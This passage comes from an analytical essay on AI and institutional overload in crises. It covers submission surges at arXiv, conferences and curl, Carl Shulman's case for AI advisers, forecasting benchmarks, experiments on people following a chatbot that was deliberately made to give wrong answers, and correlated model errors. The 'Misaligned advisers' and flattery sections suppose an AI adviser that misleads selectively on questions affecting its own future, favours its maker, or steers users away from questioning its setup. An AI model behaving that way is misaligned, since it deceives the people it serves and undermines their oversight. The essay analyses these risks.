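It would help less if 1,000 people used AI to raise 1,000 different legal objections. Each might need its own answer, and an official or judge would have to take responsibility for that answer. The number of distinct points is therefore a better guide to the burden on a public body than the number of submissions, and AI could increase either. A good AI system could also draft the answers, but an agency that sends out a wrong answer may have to defend it in court.

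### Why some added capacity and others rationed

| Case | Intake | Responders' use of AI | Main remedy | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 20,569 in September 2024, 40,363 in September 2026 | Better moderation tools planned | Two papers a month per submitter | Record 42,152 submissions in October |
| STOC | About 800 papers for 2026, 1,665 for 2027 | Reviewers may use AI | Five papers per author, and a video for each | Decisions due in February 2027 |
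| ICLR | About 20,000 papers for 2026, 60,000 for 2027 | AI comments on reviews, in a 2025 trial | Limits on authors, strictest for teams without a reviewer | Intake tripled, other effects not yet known |
| AAAI | About 15,000 papers for 2025, over 30,000 for 2026 | One AI review per paper, beside the human ones | Nearly three times as many committee members | Reviewed 22,977 papers in full |
| curl | 3–4 reports a week in 2025, about 10 a day at a peak in 2026 | AI code analysers and review bots | Minor reports handled in public | 11 of 41 problems from one batch open after 13 days |

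A shortage of AI help doesn't explain the rationing. STOC limits submissions even though it lets its reviewers use AI, and at AAAI's prices, an AI review of every STOC paper would cost less than $1,700. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, points out that AI can improve the speed and quality of both research and reviewing, and proposes redesigning the whole system of conferences and journals to take account of this.

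Automatic checking explains part of the pattern. In security, AI has made it easy to produce a short program that triggers a bug, which used to be a hard part of the reporter's work. Anyone can run the program to see whether the bug is real, which is probably one reason invented reports disappeared. But no program can settle whether the bug endangers anyone, because that depends on how people use curl, and the 45 reports got this question wrong. Similarly, an arXiv moderator can quickly confirm that a cited paper doesn't exist, and arXiv punishes such citations directly. Deciding whether a paper is too thin to be worth posting takes judgement, and arXiv resorted to a cap to deal with thin papers.

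The ICLR organisers make much the same distinction, between whether a paper is correct and whether it is significant. Correctness is mostly objective, though it can take enormous work to verify, while significance is subjective. Better AI could make correctness much easier to verify, especially in mathematics, where computers can check a formal proof. The organisers insist that people will continue to decide what is important.

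Rules that hold people responsible also set a minimum for the human-speed share in the queueing model, and faster AI can't reduce it. STOC's rules make committee members answerable for every review and decision, whatever tools they use. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), which surveys the practices of AI and medical conferences and journals, also recommends keeping human authority over the most important decisions.

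That minimum is partly a choice. If King and Worthington are right that AI reviews are now better than good human ones, a conference could let AI make most decisions and accept as many submissions as people sent. Its organisers might have good reasons not to, such as wanting the community to decide for itself what it finds interesting. Or they may not have caught up with what the newest models can do, in which case some of today's rationing will end as they catch up. The trials can't yet distinguish between these explanations.

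Limits on each person also seem to be a weak way to limit the total, because they restrict how many papers each person submits but not how many people use AI to write them. Moving some of the burden back to the people who created it looks more promising. ICLR favours teams that bring a reviewer, STOC makes authors demonstrate their understanding, and AISLE's staff helped to fix what they found.

### Routine caseloads and emergencies

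A government facing several crises would find most of this harder. The papers and bug reports were largely independent of each other, so different people could take them in any order. Delay usually did little harm and mistakes were usually reversible, since a rejected author can try another conference and a programmer can correct a bad fix. The questions were also of a familiar kind, as when a reviewer who has checked other theorems is given a new one.

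Rationing, like a trading halt, also works only where everyone has to go through one system. A government can't limit how many confrontations its rivals start. It also can't expect a hostile state to help handle the work that state creates, so remedies that shift work back to its source would mostly be unavailable too.

In other ways, a government could handle overload more easily than arXiv. arXiv depends on volunteers with other jobs, and no government will pay for a thousand more of them. In an emergency, a government can reassign staff, spend money and suspend its own procedures. Its officials might also accept AI's judgement more readily if the alternative were disaster, though this would not necessarily be an improvement.

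The cases are also a biased sample. People write about a flood of submissions when they are struggling with it, and a project that handled twice as many reports with AI's help would have little reason to publish an account. On the other hand, computer scientists and programmers adopt AI earlier than most officials, so their institutions may show AI-assisted responders at their best.

The size of the surge differs too. Loads at the conferences and arXiv doubled or tripled over one or two years, while the queueing model assumed a tenfold increase. Only curl's load exceeded that, and only for days at a time.

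## Does AI advice make decision-makers better or worse under pressure?

Reviewers and programmers mostly use AI to check familiar kinds of work. A leader in a crisis also needs sound advice on what is likely to happen and how to respond. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued in detail that AI could provide it. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he went through the COVID-19 pandemic from beginning to end and described what trusted AI advisers would have changed.

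### How AI advisers might have changed the pandemic

Shulman started with the period before the COVID-19 outbreak, when experts had long expected another pandemic and considered coronaviruses a leading candidate after SARS and MERS. He put the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion. If a pandemic that costly has, say, a 1% chance of starting in any year, the expected loss is $100 billion a year, so he thought spending that much on prevention was worthwhile. A credible adviser could have made this case to governments. The money could have paid for surveillance that identified the virus when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

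Local officials in China may have held back bad news to protect their careers. Shulman imagined AI giving national leaders forecasts of how badly an uncontrolled outbreak could hurt them, based on more reports than any human staff could read. He also imagined that a local official who raised the alarm on an honest AI's advice would have had some protection from angry superiors.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed a faulty test and meanwhile stopped others from using their own. Shulman thought a trusted adviser could have given the president a reason to overrule the agency by showing him the harm the delay would do, including to his chances at the next election.

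Shulman expected large gains from faster vaccines. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to mass-produce vaccines before trials had finished, was big by historical standards, but he thought it worth spending at least ten times as much. He also thought European countries that haggled over prices lost $10 or $100 for each dollar they saved. Politicians were afraid of paying for a vaccine that failed. Shulman argued that if everyone could see what an honest AI recommended, ignoring the advice would be more dangerous for a politician than following it.

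The adviser could also have pointed out specific delays, such as committees that went home for the weekend without deciding. It could have recommended challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to learn sooner whether a vaccine works. Later in the pandemic, conservatives who distrusted vaccines might have believed an AI system built by other conservatives.

Overload caused few of these failures. The officials in Shulman's account often had time to act but lost it through caution or self-protection. An AI adviser that corrected this would help a government more than an adviser that only read faster. It might have helped Israel's leaders in 1973, who postponed a discussion until it was too late.

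But Shulman knew in hindsight which disputed ideas had turned out well. An AI system consulted in early 2020 could have learned from the history of vaccines that they take many years to develop, and Shulman criticised people for relying too heavily on that same history.

### Trust and political incentives

One of the objections raised by Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, was that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments, however intelligent the adviser. Shulman replied that some people already predict social and political events better than others, so relevant knowledge exists, though politicians and voters can't easily tell who has it.

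Wiblin also doubted that people would trust an AI system just because it had an excellent record. Shulman answered that leaders wouldn't have to persuade everybody. A president could use a system that political allies had built or checked, and AI could do the work of trusted experts who are in short supply. He thought that if even 5% of voters switched parties because of such advice, the political effect could be enormous.

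The most difficult objection was that politicians might use AI advice to gain power. Wiblin suggested that Democrats who were sceptical of a fast vaccine before the 2020 election might have asked their own advisers how to delay it. Shulman thought most people would find deliberate sabotage horrible, and that it would help a party only if voters blamed the wrong side, which AI could help them avoid. That reply assumes that enough voters consult a good AI system, but so far only a small minority use chatbots for news.

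Shulman's case needs advisers that are accurate and that people have good reason to trust. Researchers have made more progress in testing accuracy.

### AI forecasts against expert forecasts

Shulman said in the interview that language models were not yet very good at forecasting, but they have since improved greatly. The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events. *AIA Forecaster* had reported parity on the same benchmark in November 2025, but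 described the benchmark as relatively easy.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison was with people who had stopped competing. The company has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the institute has acknowledged the problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Another problem is that entrants can see the current market price when they answer questions from prediction platforms. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 entrants had demonstrably beaten that price by August. Among those with enough results to test, 442 would have done better by copying it. In a sudden crisis, there may be no well-informed market to copy.

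The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professionals and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

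In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he now thinks the best language models are close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results support his view.

Near-parity with superforecasters would be a big improvement for most ministers, who can't consult a team of them in the middle of the night. But these contests test forecasts of what will happen, and a leader also needs to know what *would* happen under each option. The leader tries only one option, so nobody can score a forecast of how Khrushchev would have responded to an air strike on Cuba.

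Training has a similar limit because, as Shulman pointed out, there is only one history. A model that learns about the 2008 recession also learns a lot about unemployment and health in the same years. Developers could find a million fairly separate cases for predicting what will happen to individual workers, but not for predicting what will happen in confrontations between nuclear powers.

### Right and wrong advice under a time limit

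Good advice helps only if people can tell when to follow it. Shaw and Nave tested this in three experiments, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants answered seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it actually costs 5 cents.

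Some participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a confident explanation either way. These participants could use it as much as they liked or ignore it.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people. Those with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

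In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some of the 450 participants could earn money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Both experiments included one puzzle without the chatbot, for comparison.

| Condition | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
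| Experiment 1, everyone | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Experiment 3, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Experiment 3, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

For the second and third experiments, the last two columns cover only people who used the chatbot at least twice. These people chose to use it, so they may differ from the others in ways that affect their scores.

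With correct advice from a chatbot and 30 seconds to answer, these users did much better than people with unlimited time and no chatbot. This is good evidence for the hopeful view, since accurate advice more than made up for the lost time. When the chatbot was wrong, users with the same time limit got only about one answer in eight right. Shaw and Nave found no reliable sign that the time limit made people worse at telling good advice from bad, but people were already poor at this without the limit.

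We can use the table to estimate how accurate an adviser must be to help on average. Without a time limit, frequent users would match the score of people without AI if the chatbot were right about 44% of the time. With 30 seconds, it would have to be right only about 35% of the time, because people without AI do much worse under that limit. An adviser too inaccurate to help a government with plenty of time could therefore still help one that has to decide quickly. This assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful, which isn't true in a nuclear crisis.

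Rewards and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, though the experiment can't show how much of this came from the money and how much from the feedback. Frequent users whose chatbot was wrong still did worse than people who had no chatbot. Leaders usually have strong reasons to get a decision right, but they rarely learn within seconds whether they did.

An older experiment, UC Merced's *Study* (2024), came closer to a crisis. People made simulated life-or-death decisions, and a robot then agreed or disagreed with them. Researchers had told them that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong. Its advice was random, but about two thirds of people changed their minds when it disagreed. Lab Manager reports that their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices about 50%. The great improvements in AI since 2024 matter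 little here because the study tested how people react to useless advice.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that pressure could improve or worsen people's use of AI advice, depending on the conditions, so higher stakes don't reliably make people more careful.

Unlike these participants, a minister would have expert staff and could ask several people to check an answer. But an attentive person could work out the correct answers to the puzzles in a minute or two, and finding the flaw in a confident assessment of a rival's intentions would take much longer.

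### What the public hears

Leaders also have to respond to a public that may be getting its own AI advice. The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a fairly easy test of that advice, because the date was fixed and governments had published the voting rules. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on common questions from Google's search suggestions.

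In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In 5.9%, the mistake could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. Such answers made up about a third of Claude's, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The tools gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

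Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. Innovating for the Public Good said it had found similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 0.5% of American conversations on its consumer app were about elections or voting. The company expected more as election day approached.

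The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it is important to compare chatbots with what voters would otherwise do, since few will spend hours researching in a county clerk's office. He said that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate. This is a fair defence of using chatbots to choose between candidates, but a weaker defence of using them to check deadlines, which voters can usually look up on an official website.

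Outdated answers would be a worse problem in an intelligence explosion than in an election. Voting rules change every few years, while evacuation orders or advice on a new virus can change within a day. A chatbot whose information lags by a week would give few wrong answers about elections but many about a fast-moving emergency.

### Advice that confirms what people already think

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot's wrong answer was also the one many people would have thought of first. A flattering adviser has a similar effect, because expert agreement gives people a reason to stop thinking. Robert Kennedy saw human advisers do this to his brother, President Kennedy. An AI adviser could do it more consistently and to everyone in the room.

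Shulman doubted that many people would choose a service that openly promised to lie to them. But people like media that affirm their beliefs, and he thought they might accept flattery if they had a respectable excuse for it. For example, someone could ask an AI system to protect their religious or political commitments and then let it choose what they read and whom they talk to. The system could eventually steer them away from asking how it had been set up.

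Shulman described how an authoritarian ruling party might use AI to raise its members' scores on a loyalty index. The highest scores might go to people who sincerely believe whatever the party currently says, and some of them would become its next leaders. Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking it was terrible in many ways. A successful loyalty programme could keep anyone with such doubts from reaching power, leaving the government without people who could recognise its mistakes.

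AI could also make persuasion much easier. Few scientists will argue that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, so that view has few capable defenders. With abundant AI labour, Shulman said, any fringe position could have a large body of polished and consistent propaganda. Conversations with GPT-4 have weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, but similar methods could presumably spread false beliefs too.

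Shulman's best guess was still that AI would greatly improve public understanding, because many people want the truth and AI could make honest sources easier to recognise. He also expected leaders to want accurate advice, since they can lose power by making bad decisions. But that incentive works slowly, because flattery is pleasant immediately while the consequences of a bad decision may not appear for years.

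### When several advisers make the same mistake

Decision-makers can consult several AI systems as a precaution. This helps less when the systems are prone to correlated error, the tendency of advisers or systems to make the same mistake at the same time.

Suppose a leader asks five advisers a yes-or-no question and follows the majority, and each adviser is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 5.8% of the time. Now suppose that half the time all five rely on the same source, which is itself wrong 20% of the time, so they are all right or all wrong. The majority is then wrong 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5.8%, or about 13% of the time. If they always share the source, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single adviser.

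| How often the advisers share an error source | Majority is wrong | A unanimous answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Half the time | 13% | 15% |
| Always | 20% | 20% |

The last column may matter more to a leader. When five independent advisers all agree, they are almost certainly right. If they share a source half the time, their agreement is wrong about one time in seven, so a leader who treats it as proof would be badly overconfident. Adding advisers wouldn't solve this, because even with fifteen, the majority would still be wrong about 10% of the time.

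*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, did so on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors. Some of this similarity may come from faults in the tests, since good models would all appear to make the same mistake if the answer key were wrong.

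*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote among 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, fifteen models that were each right only 75% of the time would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time.

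For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. Disagreement between models can therefore be a useful sign that a person should investigate, even when a vote fails. But investigating takes human time, which an overloaded government lacks.

These results also weaken Shulman's proposal for making AI advice trustworthy. He suggested that rival parties could each train a model to predict events accurately, then use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to check which claims it represents as true. If every party's model gave the same answer, voters could trust it, much as they can trust a conclusion shared by scientists of different religions. Such checks could help expose a model designed to deceive, but they would help much less with an unintended error that all the models had learned from similar data.

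Human advisers make correlated errors too, as President Kennedy's did before the Bay of Pigs. AI advisers can therefore be useful even if they aren't independent of each other, as long as they make different mistakes from the people they advise. Some evidence that they do comes from the AAAI conference's reviewing pilot, where committee members' answers suggested that AI and human reviewers often noticed different problems.

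### Failures with few precedents

Suppose ten agencies use AI advisers, and each agency's system fails badly on 1% of days. If the systems come from separate suppliers and fail independently, three or more will fail on the same day about once every 24 years. If all ten agencies use the same supplier's system, it will fail for all of them on three or four days a year. Mutual aid would be little help on those days, because every agency would need it at once.

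A faulty AI model can keep producing advice that looks normal, so its users may not notice the fault. Governments have relied on shared technology before, including the telegraph, but users soon notice a broken telegraph line because it carries no messages. In 1962, colleagues could see that two members of Kennedy's group weren't coping. They might not have noticed errors in an AI model's advice if it was fluent and calm in tone.

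**Misaligned advisers.** A misaligned AI system has aims that conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve. In Shulman's mild example of why people might distrust an adviser's motives, someone asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and it recommends rules that favour its maker. Spies and self-interested courtiers are historical counterparts, but each usually influenced one government, whereas copies of one AI system could advise many, including both sides of a confrontation.

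An AI adviser with a good record could still be misaligned. It could give excellent advice on 999 questions and harmful advice on the one that affects its own future. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, so the trust built by 999 good answers could make people more likely to follow the harmful one. The experiments placed wrong answers at random, whereas a misaligned adviser could choose when to mislead.

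**Lost skills.** Knowledge at Wharton gives the example of a loan officer who gets used to following an AI system's recommendations. Decisions improve at first, but the officer may be unprepared for an unusual case that the system can't handle. The example illustrates the risk but doesn't measure it. Direct recommendations can still be essential when speed matters more than reflection, according to the same article.

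Officials have lost skills to technology before. Ambassadors, for example, made fewer decisions themselves once telegrams could reach them. But those decisions passed to ministers, who were people with their own judgement. If an AI system does the analysis for a whole government, there may be nobody left with recent practice at it. A government that adopted AI slowly would at least keep its skills for longer.

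### Keeping people able to disagree

Officials could write down their own judgement before they see the AI's, but this doesn't guarantee that they will stand by it. In the UC Merced study, people chose first and most still gave in when the robot disagreed. A safer rule would send any serious disagreement to a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer.

Training with planted errors also looks promising. Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that people reject more bad advice when they have a reason to be careful and are quickly told about their mistakes. A ministry can arrange both in an exercise, but not in a real crisis. It could also hold some exercises with the AI turned off to see how much skill its staff have kept.

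Buying from several suppliers protects against one going offline, but less against errors their models share. Velez suggested that election tools should draw on a curated and verified database instead of the whole internet. In an emergency, a government could publish its current instructions in a similar database, so that chatbots would be less likely to repeat old ones. No official list of correct answers exists for assessments of a rival, and people with their own sources of information remain the best check.

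### Is the historical record a worst case?

If responders could always ignore their AI advisers, they should do no worse than responders without them. Past failures would then set a limit on how badly an AI-assisted government could perform, and someone planning for an intelligence explosion could treat the handling of the July 1914 crisis as the worst case.

AI advice can make decisions worse even when people are free to ignore it. In the experiments, participants with access to a chatbot did worse on puzzles where it was wrong than people without one, because they couldn't tell when to ignore it. A government that had lost its analysts, or whose only AI supplier had failed, also couldn't go back to working without AI as the Kennedy administration did, even if it recognised the problem.

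AI-assisted responders could still do better on average. If the results of the first experiment held for a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, people with access to it would answer about 67% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 46% without it. Relying on the historical record may therefore lead us to underestimate both how well responders will usually perform and how bad the worst failures could be. Average performance is a poor guide when one failure can't be undone, and the worst failures could now hit many governments on the same day.

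For some tasks, the record of past crises can still serve as a rough worst case. If an AI system helps a health ministry plan vaccine deliveries and the plan is wrong, clinics will soon report missing doses, and experienced staff can go back to the old method. A government could extend this protection to other tasks by keeping enough people who can do the work without AI, but it would have to pay them through years when the AI did the work faster and usually better.
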